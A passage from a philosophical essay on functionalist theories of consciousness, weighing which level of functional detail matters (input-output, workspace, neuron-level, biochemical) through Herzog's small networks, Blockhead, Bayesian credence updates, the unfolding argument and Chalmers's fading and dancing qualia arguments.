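If signals travelling in both directions are enough for consciousness, then two neurons connected to each other are conscious. If synchronised firing is enough, then three neurons can be conscious. Some theorists identify conscious states with a stable resonance between competing neurons and their inputs, which requires three competing neurons, three input neurons and perhaps a seventh to control vigilance. A thermostat meets the conditions of theories that rely on loops of sensing and acting.

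Theorists can reply that a conscious system also needs something else, and Herzog and colleagues consider several candidates. Attention doesn't help, because a modeller can add it with one extra input from a second small group of neurons. Cognition doesn't help either, since a pocket calculator can find the square root of 2 better than most people. The number of neurons can't be enough by itself, since ten billion neurons in a row, each connected only to its neighbours, seem no more likely to be conscious than three.

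Complexity looks more promising. Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman once proposed a measure that is high for a group of neurons that has weak links to the rest of the network and a rich repertoire of internal states. Herzog and colleagues describe nine neurons in three clusters of three, with very weak links between clusters. The state of each neuron consists of $p$ bits, and the three neurons in a cluster agree on one bit at a time by majority vote. They take 100 milliseconds over the first bit, 50 over the second, and then half as long over each bit as over the one before it:

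$$100 + 50 + \dots + \frac{200}{2^p} = 200\left(1 - \frac{1}{2^p}\right) < 200 \text{ milliseconds}$$

The cluster reaches agreement in under a fifth of a second however large $p$ is, so a network of nine neurons can have as rich a repertoire as the modeller likes.

A theorist could also accept that small networks have a tiny amount of consciousness. Herzog and colleagues object that it's then unclear whether joining two conscious three-neuron networks would result in one consciousness, two, or one for every group of neurons that meets the condition. The same question arises for the whole brain, which contains an enormous number of such groups, although each of us seems to have only one stream of experience.

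The argument depends on our confidence that nine neurons aren't conscious, which we have no way to test. But it can be useful here without refuting any theory. Herzog and colleagues think that features such as two-way signalling are necessary for consciousness and that theorists have mistaken them for sufficient. If so, a description like "has two-way signalling" may be true of every conscious human without being what consciousness consists in, much as mean square speed matched temperature in every sample of helium.

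A later paper by Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, includes a six-neuron network that explains binocular rivalry. They don't regard it as a model of consciousness, because a theory of consciousness has to cover more than rivalry. This requirement concerns scope rather than level of detail, since a network might match a human in quite fine detail within one task and have nothing else in common with us.

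### Inputs and outputs, or neurons

Michael Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* compares two kinds of functionalism that differ mainly in the level of detail they treat as relevant. According to what he calls input-output functionalism, systems with the same input-output properties as your brain have the same mental properties as you, whatever happens in between. Mainstream functionalists also require similar internal wiring. They think that a brain has a mind because of the detailed processing among neurons throughout it, and that a system could match your inputs and outputs and have no mind.

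To show the difference, Pelczar adapts Block's Blockhead thought experiment. Surgeons remove your brain and replace it with a radio link between your nerves and a computer. The computer contains a huge workbook of spreadsheets. Whenever signals arrive from your senses, the computer finds their code in the first column of the current sheet, sends your muscles the signals listed in the second, and opens the sheet whose number is in the third. Every entry has been chosen so that your body does exactly what it would have done with its original brain.

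Blockhead is the look-up table from the experiment, extended to a whole life. Nobody could build it in practice, but it fits G1 even when G1 covers everything you might ever do, so we can't exclude it by widening the scope of the description. Anyone who denies that it has a mind has to appeal to a finer-grained description.

Pelczar defends input-output functionalism. He identifies cognitive properties, such as believing that voles are mammals, with input-output properties, but he claims only that the laws of nature connect experience to such properties. He supports the claim about experience partly with a thought experiment about replacing parts of the brain. His view of experience is a lawful functionalism like Chalmers's, but at a much coarser grain. The choice between an identity and a law is therefore independent of the choice of grain.

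Even "input and output only" needs a boundary between inside and outside. Behaviourists consider the inputs and outputs of the body, while Pelczar considers the brain's sensory and motor neurons, which a brain could have without a body. Pelczar and Chandaria and colleagues also place ordinary functionalism at different grains. Pelczar describes mainstream functionalism as a view about processing at the level of neurons, which is close to G3, although he also mentions differences in algorithm. Chandaria and colleagues think that computational functionalism, as people usually understand it, makes the method critical, which is G2. So two people who call themselves functionalists could expect opposite things of the short program.

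### When only biology can do the job

Functionalism does rule out some views, including Block's 2025 suggestion that consciousness may require biology as well as the right functional roles. Chandaria and colleagues report that his candidate for the biological mechanism is the way neurons communicate. Electrical signals travel along a neuron, which then releases chemicals that affect other neurons. A machine could carry out the same computations without this mechanism, and on Block's hypothesis it might not be conscious.

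He supports the hypothesis with evidence from evolution. Comb jellies may have been the first animals to branch off. In at least one life stage, their nervous system is electrical, with chemical connections only where it meets the outside. None of their descendants are strong candidates for consciousness, while the branch with electrochemical nervous systems led to us. This is only a weak reason to take the mechanism seriously, because the two branches also differ in many other ways. Electrochemical signalling may have helped our ancestors evolve complex behaviour without being part of what consciousness consists in.

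Pelczar contrasts Block's view, that biology adds something beyond the functions of mental states, with that of the philosopher Rosa Cao. She argued in 2022 that biology matters because only biological material can perform the functions that various mental states require.

A sourdough baker might insist on a living culture because the culture has to feed on the flour, multiply and sour the dough over many hours, and no powder does all this. She is then describing a role, even though only living things fill it. But if she would still reject a powder that did all this, she requires life in addition to the role. Cao's view is like the first position and Block's is like the second.

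So a functionalist has to reject Block's hypothesis but can accept Cao's. The more of a neuron's chemical and metabolic work the role includes, the fewer materials can fill it, and perhaps only living tissue can fit the description G4. A weaker version of Seth's biological naturalism is a view of this kind, on which the relevant organisation is functional but only living systems can have it. Both Block's hypothesis and Cao's view would support what Saad calls the biological requirement, the claim that being conscious requires having biological states, at least given the laws of nature. A functionalist can therefore think that no computer will ever be conscious.

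Functionalism and Block's view may differ less than they seem to. Chandaria and colleagues mention a long tradition, going back to Bertrand Russell, on which physics describes things only by what they do. An electron's charge, for instance, is a matter of how it affects and responds to other things. If everything we know about the chemistry of neurons also describes only what things do, Block's extra condition could be a very fine-grained functional condition. A functionalist who allows such fine-grained conditions would have little left to disagree with Block about. To keep functionalism distinct from views like Block's, we need to limit how fine-grained a functional description may be, and functionalists haven't agreed on a limit.

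### Is there a single critical grain?

Perhaps no single level of detail is critical. Chandaria and colleagues attribute this worry to Milinkovic and Aru (2026) and to Seth. Consciousness may require features at several levels, or relations between levels, such as the way whole-brain rhythms both depend on single neurons and influence them.

Suppose the photographer now wants to take a portrait. She still needs two bulbs on, but one of them must be bulb A, which lights the sitter's face. To know whether she can take the picture, she needs to know both how many bulbs are on and whether A is on. Neither of these descriptions is coarser than the other, because each makes a distinction the other leaves out.

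Chandaria and colleagues reply that a single critical level is an idealisation. If a theory has requirements at several levels, they count the finest as critical, since each finer level includes everything the coarser ones describe. For the portrait, the finest level is the full list of which bulbs are on. This list determines whether the photographer can take the picture, but it has sixteen classes. Eight would be enough, defined by whether A is on and how many of the other three are.

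The extra detail could mislead us about consciousness. Suppose consciousness depends only on having a workspace and regulating one's own energy supply, with no need for anything like neurons. By this rule the critical level would be the organismic one, because energy regulation first appears there. A robot that ran the short program and kept itself supplied with energy would meet both requirements. But it wouldn't fit G4, which also includes the neuron-level pattern, so anyone who used G4 as the test would wrongly exclude it. Chandaria and colleagues allow for extra levels between the five and acknowledge that a branching diagram would represent such theories more faithfully than a single chain, but they leave that for future work.

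Functionalists handle relations between scales more easily. Their hierarchy orders descriptions without implying a direction of causation. A description fine enough to include both the neurons and the rhythms will also include how they affect each other. Functionalists can accept such a description because it is still an account of what the parts do.

On the stronger version of Seth's view, the brain's predictions about the body are so closely bound up with the metabolism of living cells that we can't specify a role separately from what fills it. Chandaria and colleagues, including Seth, admit that their formalism only approximates this view. Functionalists can't accept the view itself, however much detail they include, because they need a role that we could describe without already requiring the system to be alive.

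## Can evidence from humans pick out the right level of detail?

Nearly all the evidence about consciousness comes from people, because people can say what they experience. Experiments on people can show a good deal about which functions go with consciousness, but much less about how finely we have to describe those functions. So even many such experiments may not tell a functionalist whether being conscious consists in fitting G1, G2, G3 or G4, the four increasingly detailed descriptions of the woman watching the screen.

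### Four hypotheses about the same people

Suppose this functionalist gives a credence of 0.1 to the hypothesis that G1 is the critical grain, 0.4 to G2, 0.3 to G3 and 0.2 to G4. A credence is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, and these four are invented for the example. He then reads every study of healthy adults, awake and asleep, including the trials in which they saw a face and the trials in which they missed it. Bayes' rule gives the credences he should have after learning this evidence, $D$:

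$$P(G_i \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid G_i)\,P(G_i)}{\sum_j P(D \mid G_j)\,P(G_j)}$$

$P(G_i)$ is his credence that $G_i$ is critical, and $P(D \mid G_i)$ is the probability of the evidence if $G_i$ is critical. Healthy people fit all four descriptions when awake. In dreamless sleep they fit none, because a sleeper doesn't respond as G1 requires and the other three descriptions include G1. So whichever description is critical, he should expect the same people to be conscious at the same times. If the evidence has probability 0.7 on each hypothesis, the calculation looks like this.

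| Critical grain | Credence before | Credence × 0.7 | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.1 |
| G2 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.4 |
| G3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.3 |
| G4 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.2 |

The products add up to 0.7, and dividing each by 0.7 gives the credences he started with. The same would happen with any probability above zero that was the same in every row. Larger studies of the same kind of people wouldn't help, just as more precise measurements of helium wouldn't have helped the physicists who had no other gas.

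Chandaria and colleagues make a similar assumption in a statistical model, that evidence about a system has no bearing on which of their five levels is critical. For each level, they multiply the credence that it is critical by the probability that the system has the right organisation at that level, then add up the results. For a healthy human with all 37 of the model's indicators of consciousness, the total is 1.000 however they distribute the credences. For a fly, using made-up data, it is 0.841 when most of the credence goes to the two coarsest levels and 0.976 when most goes to the two finest. The fly's total varies because the fly has more of the indicators at some levels than at others.

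Some people don't fit all the descriptions. Patients with complete locked-in syndrome, like the one Cohen and Dennett describe, are conscious but totally paralysed, so they produce no more voluntary behaviour than someone in a coma. If the locked-in patient is conscious and the coma patient isn't, consciousness can't supervene on the inputs and outputs of the body. Chandaria and colleagues think this is a good reason to put little credence on the coarsest level, G1. But if the functionalist gives up G1 altogether, his credences in G2, G3 and G4 rise to about 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22, in the same proportions as before, so he has learned nothing about which of the three is right.

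The evidence may not rule out even G1. Pelczar draws the boundary at the brain's own sensory and motor neurons, and a locked-in patient's brain may still send out signals that a comatose brain doesn't. In *The measurement of consciousness*, Gamez (2014) mentions patients who communicated by imagining that they were playing tennis or walking around a house while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The scanner gave these patients a new kind of output, and researchers judged from how they used it that they were conscious.

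### How far reports can go

Reports alone don't seem able to favour one grain over another, even when researchers interfere with the brain. Suppose researchers change some detail of a person's brain. If everything the person would report stays the same, the researchers have no sign that the experience has changed. If some report does change, then the person's outputs no longer depend on inputs in the same way, so someone who thinks G1 is critical will expect a change in experience too.

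This argument is right about reports alone, but researchers usually also trust reports, and that trust affects how much a report should change their credences. Suppose a drug changes the chemistry of someone's neurons so much that they no longer fit G4, but leaves everything in G3 as it was. Suppose also that if G4 were critical, the drug would change the person's experience. The person says that everything looks the same. If the functionalist thinks there is a 0.9 chance that a person on this drug would notice and report any change in experience, he should multiply his credence of 0.2 in G4 by 0.1. After he rescales the four credences to add up to 1, G4 has about 0.024. But if he thinks the person would say the same things whether or not the experience changed, the same report leaves his credence in G4 at 0.2.

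Gamez sets out what this trust involves. He argues that scientists have to assume, at least during their experiments, that people's reports vary with their experience and that no experience is beyond the reach of report. At full strength, these assumptions imply that two states can't differ in experience without differing in what the person could report. If $g_1$ is the description of a system's inputs and outputs, and $E$ is its experience, we can write this as:

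$$g_1(s) = g_1(s') \ \Rightarrow\ E(s) = E(s')$$

This is the claim that experience supervenes on G1. Gamez limits his assumptions to experiments on normally functioning adult brains, and he allows that people may have inaccessible experiences outside such experiments. Within those limits the assumptions are reasonable, and experiments on consciousness would be hard to do without something like them. But a researcher who applies them to every possible system has assumed rather than discovered that G1 is critical.

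Studying my own brain wouldn't give me better evidence than studying other people's, even though I don't need anyone's report to know what I am experiencing. If I notice a change in my experience, I can mention it, so the change has already affected what I would report. If I can't notice it, I have no more evidence of it than anyone else.

Better predictions don't favour a finer grain either. A theory that includes ignition, the sudden burst of activity in G3, may predict on each trial whether someone will see a faint face, which G1 can't do. But someone who thinks G1 is critical can also use everything neuroscientists know about neurons to predict what people will report. In the same way, a football fan who knows that winning consists in scoring more goals can use the players' fitness to predict who will win.

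### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, use mathematics to reach a stronger conclusion. They argue against any theory on which consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, such as integrated information theory or recurrent processing theory. A recurrent network has connections that loop back, while a feedforward network only sends signals forwards. Given enough neurons, either kind can approximate any input-output function as closely as we like. So we can replace any recurrent network with a feedforward one that does the same thing, although the feedforward one may need many more neurons. This replacement is called unfolding.

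According to integrated information theory, a feedforward network is never conscious. We could imagine two robots that give the same answers in every experiment, although the theory implies that only one of them is conscious. We could tell them apart only by looking inside, because electrical or magnetic stimulation of their networks is just another input. Doerig and colleagues reply that we can't assume from the start that what we find inside is a sign of consciousness, because we are still trying to discover how the two are related. They conclude that such theories are either false or outside science.

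*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (Hanson and Walker, 2020) gives the example of a tollbooth controller that lifts a barrier when it has received eight quarters. The controller needs eight internal states, which it can store in three bits. Hanson and Walker label these states in two ways. One labelling leads to a circuit with feedback, to which integrated information theory attributes some consciousness, and the other leads to a circuit without feedback, to which it attributes none. Both circuits go through corresponding states and lift the barrier after the same coin. Supporters of the theory accept results like this. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* describes three networks that count eight coins in the same way but have different causal structures, and concludes that being is not the same as doing.

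Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, reply that this undermines the theory's foundations. Its axioms come from people's reports of their experience, but Herzog and colleagues see no reason to trust those reports if experience can vary without affecting anything measurable. A supporter could answer that reports and causal structure go together in ordinary human brains, so ordinary people's reports are still reliable. This answer seems fair and resembles Gamez's decision to limit his assumptions to such brains.

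The two tollbooth circuits fit the same G1 description but differ at G3, so the unfolding argument supports the claim that reports can't show whether G3 is critical. Its proponents also use it to judge which theories are scientific, but Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023) argue in *When philosophical nuance matters* that the same reasoning would rule out functionalist theories as well. Different algorithms can compute the same function, as in the case of Blockhead. If only inputs and outputs count as evidence, no experiment can show that a person has a global workspace rather than a look-up table. A theory that depends on the workspace would then be unscientific too, leaving only theories at G1.

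Herzog and colleagues reply that if we define a workspace functionally, the look-up table also has one. Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, likewise claims to prove that a broad class of functionalist theories escapes this kind of argument. But the table fits G1 and not G2, so Herzog and colleagues' reply seems to work only if "functionally" refers to inputs and outputs. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) adds that this reading requires a principled way to tell which input-output functions imply a workspace, and nobody has developed one.

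In *Falsification and consciousness* (2020), Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel extend the problem to most current theories that base their predictions on what happens inside a system. They consider replacing a system with one that gives the same reports but works differently inside. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) divides such replacements into those that change the causal structure and those that change the algorithm, which would roughly separate a system's match with G3 from its match with G2. A theory that equates consciousness with a disposition to give certain reports is safe from all these replacements, but then no report could count against it.

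Hanson and Walker draw a general rule from the tollbooth: what a theory implies about consciousness shouldn't vary with details finer than the ones we use to infer that a system is conscious. If we infer consciousness from reports, the rule requires a theory at G1. If we infer it partly from how efficiently a system uses energy, which they think is at least plausible, the rule allows more detail. So we can't use the rule to choose a grain until we have decided what counts as evidence. The rule also concerns only which theories we can test, and a theory we can't test might still be true.

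Response timing might be an exception to the unfolding argument. *Time consciousness* (2021) points out that the argument compares an input at one moment with an output at a later one, and places this assumption of discrete time at the core of the dispute. Usher and colleagues also doubt that the equivalence holds for processes that have to take a certain amount of time. But adding timing to the description of inputs and outputs gives a more detailed version of G1 that fewer systems fit. This might rule out many unfolded networks without showing that consciousness depends on anything inside the system.

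The weakest part of the argument is probably the ban on evidence from inside the brain. Physicists began with the feel of hot and cold things and crude thermometers, and later used their theory of heat to correct both. Researchers who begin with reports could similarly come to rely on measurements of the brain. Usher and colleagues recommend combining neural, behavioural and first-person evidence, and testing theories on humans before applying them to very different systems. This approach would make G2 and G3 theories scientific, since an experiment could show, for example, that people see faces without ignition. But it couldn't be used to decide between G2 and G3 if ignition accompanied every face that people see.

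### Finding out which functions matter

People can process something without being aware of it, so experimenters can find out what changes when people do become aware of it. This can help determine which functions matter within a single grain, for example how much a workspace has to do for G2 to be enough.

Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*, reviewed studies in which people used the same information with and without awareness, and asked whether awareness changed how they used it. The main difficulty is that researchers usually prevent awareness by making a stimulus weaker. If people then use it less well, this may be because they have less information about it, not because they are unaware of it. Thorat and Chopra therefore preferred studies that equalised performance on a simple task, or whose results were hard to explain by a weaker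 signal.

In one of these studies, on attention, Tsushima and colleagues (2006) asked participants to pick out two digits from a rapid stream of letters while dots moved in the background. When 5% of the dots moved in the same direction, too few for people to tell the direction, participants did much worse at finding the digits. At 20%, the effect disappeared, although the motion was much stronger. When the researchers lowered the contrast of the dots, making the motion harder to see, participants did worst at a higher percentage than before. A simple shortage of information can't easily explain why the weaker motion was more distracting. The researchers suggested that the brain can suppress a distraction better once the motion is visible.

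In another study, Persaud and colleagues (2011) tested GY, a patient with blindsight caused by damage to his left primary visual cortex. They adjusted the contrast of striped patterns until he judged their arrangement about equally well in his normal visual field (76% correct) and his blind one (79%). He reported seeing the patterns on 43% of trials in the normal field and 3% in the blind field. After each answer, he could bet on being right or take a fifty-fifty gamble. He bet on his answers about equally often for both fields, but his bets matched his accuracy better in the normal field (a correlation of 0.52, against 0.30 in the blind field). So awareness seems to go with a better ability to judge one's own accuracy.

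The third main result suggests that simple binding of features doesn't require awareness. People respond more slowly to a striped patch if it shares only its location or only its angle with the previous patch, a sign that the brain has temporarily linked the two features. Keizer and colleagues (2015) found a delay of 8.6 milliseconds when people could see the first patch and 5.8 milliseconds when they couldn't, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

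Thorat and Chopra are cautious about this evidence. The result about judging one's accuracy depends mainly on one patient, and the result about binding comes from one type of experiment, whose effects were weaker in an analysis with more participants. They also point out that a link between awareness and control of attention doesn't show that awareness causes the control, let alone that the control constitutes consciousness. Awareness and control might both come from the same underlying organisation.

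Functionalists can still use these results. They would be a problem for a theory that identified consciousness with simple binding, and would give some support to a theory that gave a central role to controlling attention. But the results don't favour G2 over G4. GY's two visual fields belong to one living brain, so neurons process the patterns whether or not he sees them.

### A dispute about signal strength

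The philosopher Matthias Michel has criticised many studies of what consciousness does for failing to control for signal strength, which is how easily a person can detect or discriminate a stimulus. A study might find that people learn to link two events only when they are conscious of both, but the unconscious stimuli may have been too faint for anyone to learn from. In his view, researchers who conclude from such studies that any animal capable of this learning is conscious are relying on a flawed comparison.

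Eric Schwitzgebel largely agrees, but in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* (2026) he questions whether researchers should always hold signal strength constant. Taller people have longer bones, so it would be absurd to study the advantages of height by comparing only people whose bones are the same length. Height can vary slightly without a change in bone length, since people are a centimetre or two taller in the morning than at night, but bone length is still a component of height. Similarly, people with blindsight can discriminate things without being conscious of them, but discrimination could still be part of consciousness. On global workspace theory, entering the workspace might partly consist in becoming available for judgements like these. Researchers who equalised discrimination would then be removing part of what they wanted to study, and it would be circular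 to use their experiments as evidence against the theory.

Michel replied in the comments that his argument about animals requires only that participants in the unconscious condition still have some useful vision. He thinks many experiments in effect make people wear glasses that blur everything, which would be a bad way to study unconscious vision. He also pointed out that unconscious discrimination happens, so workspace theorists have to allow for it. He and Schwitzgebel hardly disagree on this weaker claim. Michel's stronger claim, that differences in signal strength always distort the comparison, depends on whether signal strength is separate from consciousness in the right way.

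If Schwitzgebel is right, strict matching could make researchers miss real effects of consciousness, so the list of functions that Thorat and Chopra found may be too short. But strict matching wouldn't create the difference in GY's bets. The dispute also shows that even a comparison between functions depends on a theory, because researchers need some idea of whether a function belongs to consciousness before they can hold it constant.

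### Causes of the right size

Since reports can't settle the right level of detail, a functionalist might look for a principle about causes instead. Gamez suggests that whatever consciousness is identical with should be able to cause people's reports of it. Brain scanners often measure blood flow, which peaks seconds after neurons fire, so the measured change can match an experience without being a candidate for the experience itself. This test is useful, but it doesn't select a level of detail. When a car knocks over a tree, we can correctly describe the cause as the car or as its atoms. By the same reasoning, both a workspace and the neurons that make it up cause reports.

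Stephen Yablo's idea of proportional causes is more directly about the level of detail. He imagines a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a scarlet triangle, it would have pecked at a crimson one too, so "red" describes the cause better than "scarlet", which is too specific, or "coloured", which is too general. James Woodward has defended a similar way of choosing between levels of explanation, based on what would happen if we changed one variable and not another.

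Suppose the woman watching the screen says "seven". She would have said the same thing if slightly different neurons had broadcast the seven, so G2 may well be the right level of detail for explaining her report. But to explain her experience, we need to know whether she would have had it if something other than living neurons had broadcast the seven. Yablo can say what the pigeon would do if shown crimson, but nobody can answer the question about her experience without already having a view about the critical grain. Using proportionality to choose among G2, G3 and G4 therefore presupposes an answer.

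In 2020 Colin Klein, Jakob Hohwy and Tim Bayne proposed that researchers look for difference makers instead of neural correlates. Difference makers are factors whose variation changes whether or how someone is conscious. This approach suits experimenters, because changing things in the brain is easier than proving that one activity is sufficient for an experience. But there are difference makers at every level of detail. If the blood supply to a person's brain stops, they become unconscious within seconds. The lack of blood changes the neurons' metabolism and stops ignition and broadcasting, so all three are difference makers.

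Something that never varies can't be a difference maker, but it may still be necessary. In an ordinary room, striking a match makes the difference between fire and no fire, but the fire also needs the oxygen that is always there. Every person we have studied has living neurons that communicate by releasing chemicals. If consciousness required that kind of communication, as Block suggests, we might never discover this by looking at what distinguishes one person's experience from another's. Searching for difference makers therefore helps to find the functions that vary in people, but doesn't pick out the right level of detail.

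### Parts and wholes

Carl Craver's mutual manipulability criterion is meant to identify the parts of a mechanism. In his 2007 account, something is a component of a process if it is part of the system, changing it changes the process, and changing the process changes it. Heart muscle passes this test because damaging it makes the heart pump less, and making the heart pump more makes the muscle work harder. A neuroscientist could apply the same test to activity in the temporal cortex. If silencing that activity stops someone from seeing faces, and getting them to see a face increases it, the activity appears to be part of what seeing a face consists in.

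Philosophers have objected that we can't change a whole without changing its parts. If seeing a face consists in certain activity, then anything that makes a person see a face also changes that activity directly. Showing someone a face also changes activity in their retina. We would like to say that the retina responds to the picture and not to the experience, but an experiment that changes the picture, the experience and the retinal activity together can't establish this.

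Even if Craver's supporters can answer the objection, the criterion still applies equally well at every level of detail. Broadcasting, mutual excitation between neurons and the release of transmitters can all pass it. This is no problem for Craver's own aim of explaining how mechanisms work, since a mechanism can have parts within parts. But a list of components won't show which of them a different system could do without. The criterion also requires us to identify the whole process before we look for its parts, so we first need to know what we count as seeing a face. Someone who has decided that a machine could see faces will look for different parts from someone who thinks that only an animal could.

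### Treating consciousness as a natural kind

Chemists count all atoms with 17 protons as chlorine, whether they have 18 neutrons or 20, because this difference has little effect on how chlorine behaves. They started with a group of properties that went together, found something that explained them, and chose the level of detail accordingly. In 2020, Tim Bayne and Nicholas Shea argued for studying consciousness in a similar way, as a natural kind. Researchers would start with several rough tests of consciousness, such as reports, flexible behaviour and the ability to learn in certain ways. If people tend to pass or fail these tests together, a single underlying property may explain why, and researchers could use it to improve the tests.

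Unlike the other criteria, this reasoning could select a grain, because its aim is to find the description that best explains the whole pattern. However, chemists could compare the two kinds of chlorine, whereas in healthy people the chemistry of neurons is never missing while their broadcasting continues. Any explanation in terms of G2 therefore has a companion in terms of G4. Bayne and others have since proposed extending the tests from clear cases to populations that are progressively less like them. Chandaria and colleagues, who choose a set of levels at the start, consider this complementary to their own approach. Natural-kind research might show whether those levels are the right ones.

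To see how a new population could help, suppose that a machine fits G2 but not G3, and that it passes the tests that go together in humans. The functionalist thinks that a conscious machine would have a 0.8 chance of passing and an unconscious one a 0.2 chance. The machine would be conscious if G1 or G2 were critical, so he multiplies his credences in those two by 0.8 and the others by 0.2. After rescaling, his credences are:

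$$G_1: 0.16, \qquad G_2: 0.64, \qquad G_3: 0.12, \qquad G_4: 0.08$$

This is a large change from 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. But he might instead think that an unconscious machine would pass just as easily, perhaps because its designers built it to behave like a person. Both chances would then be 0.8, and his credences wouldn't change. To choose between 0.2 and 0.8, he needs to know how often unconscious systems that fit G2 pass such tests, and healthy people can't provide any examples.

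There might also be no single property to find. Jewellers once treated jade as one kind of stone, but it turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If one property explained why results on the tests for consciousness were correlated in humans, and a different property explained the correlation in some machines, researchers using the natural-kind approach would identify both properties. They would still have to decide whether both were consciousness.

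## Can argument settle the level of detail, or is there nothing to settle?

Healthy people fit all four descriptions of the workspace at once, so experiments on them can't show which one matters. Philosophers can imagine someone who gradually stops fitting one description while still fitting the others. In the best-known arguments of this kind, electronic parts replace a person's neurons. If these arguments work, they limit how much detail a functionalist needs. Other philosophers think no evidence or argument will settle the level of detail because there is no fact about which level is right.

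### Fading qualia

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache feels. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) defends his principle of organisational invariance with two arguments. Both suppose the principle is false and try to show that something incredible follows.

Suppose that a silicon system, which Chalmers calls Robot, could have the same functional organisation as a conscious person and feel nothing. Surgeons could then turn the person into a copy of Robot in small steps. They replace one neuron with a chip that responds to the same electrical and chemical signals with the same outputs. Then they replace the neuron next to it, and because the two chips can communicate digitally, they leave out the chemistry between them. They carry on until no neurons remain. Every system in the series has the same organisation, so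 each one talks and acts as the original person would.

The original person has rich experience and Robot has none, so experience must either vanish at a single step or fade gradually. If it vanished at a single step, replacing one neuron, or even a few molecules inside it, could switch off a whole field of experience. No known fundamental law of nature has such an abrupt break.

If experience fades, someone in the middle of the series must have faint experience. Chalmers calls him Joe and imagines him at a basketball game. Joe talks about the players' bright red and yellow uniforms, complains about the noise and says that his head is throbbing. But he sees only a tepid pink, hears a distant rumble and feels the mildest twinge. He is rational and attentive, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he feels. Chalmers thinks it much more plausible that Joe's experience hasn't faded at all, in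 which case Robot is conscious too.

John Searle suggested that someone in Joe's position might know he was going blind and want to cry out, while his voice calmly described a red object. Chalmers replies that Joe would then need new beliefs, new desires and new amazement, and nothing in his brain could correspond to them, since his remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done anyway. Some real patients are blind and insist that they can see, but Chalmers points out that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's isn't.

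### Dancing qualia

The fading argument leaves open the possibility that Robot's experiences differ from ours. Robot might see blue where we see red, and the systems in between might see intermediate colours without being wrong about how vivid or varied their experience is. The dancing argument is meant to rule this out.

Suppose a person sees red and their silicon counterpart sees blue. If surgeons turn one into the other by replacing a tenth of the brain at a time, two neighbouring systems must have noticeably different experiences, because ten unnoticeable changes wouldn't add up to the difference between red and blue. The surgeons build a silicon copy of the tenth that differs between those two systems and install it in the person's head beside the original circuit, with a switch that determines which circuit affects the rest of the brain. When they flip the switch, the apple on the person's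 desk should seem to change from red to blue, and if they keep flipping it, the colour should alternate. But the brain's organisation is the same whichever circuit is in use, so the person doesn't react and judges that nothing has changed.

Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's situation, because the change is sudden and the person is looking straight at it. He also warns that if such changes were possible, they might be happening to all of us, since the molecules in our neurons change constantly.

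He admits that some gaps remain. The person wouldn't notice a shift between two nearly identical shades, or perhaps a change at the edge of vision. The surgeons also couldn't directly swap in a circuit that ran much faster or slower than the original. These gaps seem minor, because it would be odd if experience depended on organisation in the centre of vision and on something else at the edge.

### How much detail the arguments show to be enough

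If the arguments are sound, experience supervenes on any functional organisation fine enough to fix a system's behavioural dispositions. Chalmers thinks that the level of neurons probably suffices and that a coarser level might also work. In terms of the woman watching the screen, the chip with an electronic part for each of her neurons would see what she sees. If $g_3$ is a system's description at G3, the neuron-level causal pattern, and $E$ is its experience, then

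$$g_3(s) = g_3(s') \ \Rightarrow\ E(s) = E(s')$$

The critical grain would then not be G4, which adds chemistry and metabolism, but G3 might still include more detail than necessary. Any two systems that match at G3 also match at G2, the level of competition and broadcast, so the formula would be true even if G2 were critical. The functionalist who gave credences of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 to the four grains would drop G4 and rescale the others to 0.125, 0.5 and 0.375.

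Even the case against G4 needs care. Chalmers says that if the glial cells around neurons affect the brain's processing, the surgeons must replace them with working equivalents too. The same should apply to any chemical or metabolic process that changes how the system would behave. In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen notes that the principle of organisational invariance could be true even if every conscious system has neurons, because the laws of nature may prevent other materials from having the required organisation. Someone who agrees with Cao that only living material can do what neurons do can therefore accept the principle.

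Chalmers himself points out that the arguments don't show that consciousness consists in organisation. *What Is a Mind?* presents a similar argument about replacing the brain chunk by chunk, and draws the stronger conclusion that the causal pattern of the brain's parts makes the mind what it is. But we would equally expect experience to survive the replacement if the pattern were only connected to experience by a law.

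### Whether people would notice

Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, denies that an unnoticed change in experience would be absurd. Whichever circuit is in use, the front of the brain receives the same signals. If introspection depends on those signals, it would miss the change.

This seems right. A shopkeeper who counts the till every night will discover most thefts, but she won't notice if someone swaps her banknotes for perfect forgeries. Her record of catching ordinary thieves is no evidence that nobody has done this. Similarly, people usually notice large changes in their experience, but as far as we know, their brains' organisation changes in those cases too. Chalmers himself says this about falling asleep. We have no independent evidence about whether people would notice a change in experience that left their brains' organisation unchanged.

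His warning that unnoticed changes might be happening to all of us should worry opponents who think that experience depends on the exact position of molecules, but not those who think it depends on electrochemical signalling, because a person's neurons signal in that way throughout life.

Anyone who thinks that Robot feels nothing already thinks that its reports of experience are false. Chalmers allows that a system with no experience might make such false reports, since it has no subject to be mistaken, but he thinks Joe is different because he is conscious. Yet Joe's reports come from the same organisation as Robot's, so it isn't clear why someone who distrusts Robot's reports should trust Joe's merely because he still has some neurons.

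Someone might also object that switching between circuits could itself alter how the system functions, so that the person could notice. Chalmers partly answers this by giving both circuits the same inputs, which should keep their states matched until the switch. The doubt about introspection is more serious, because no improvement in the surgery would remove it.

### Pelczar's spreadsheet cortex

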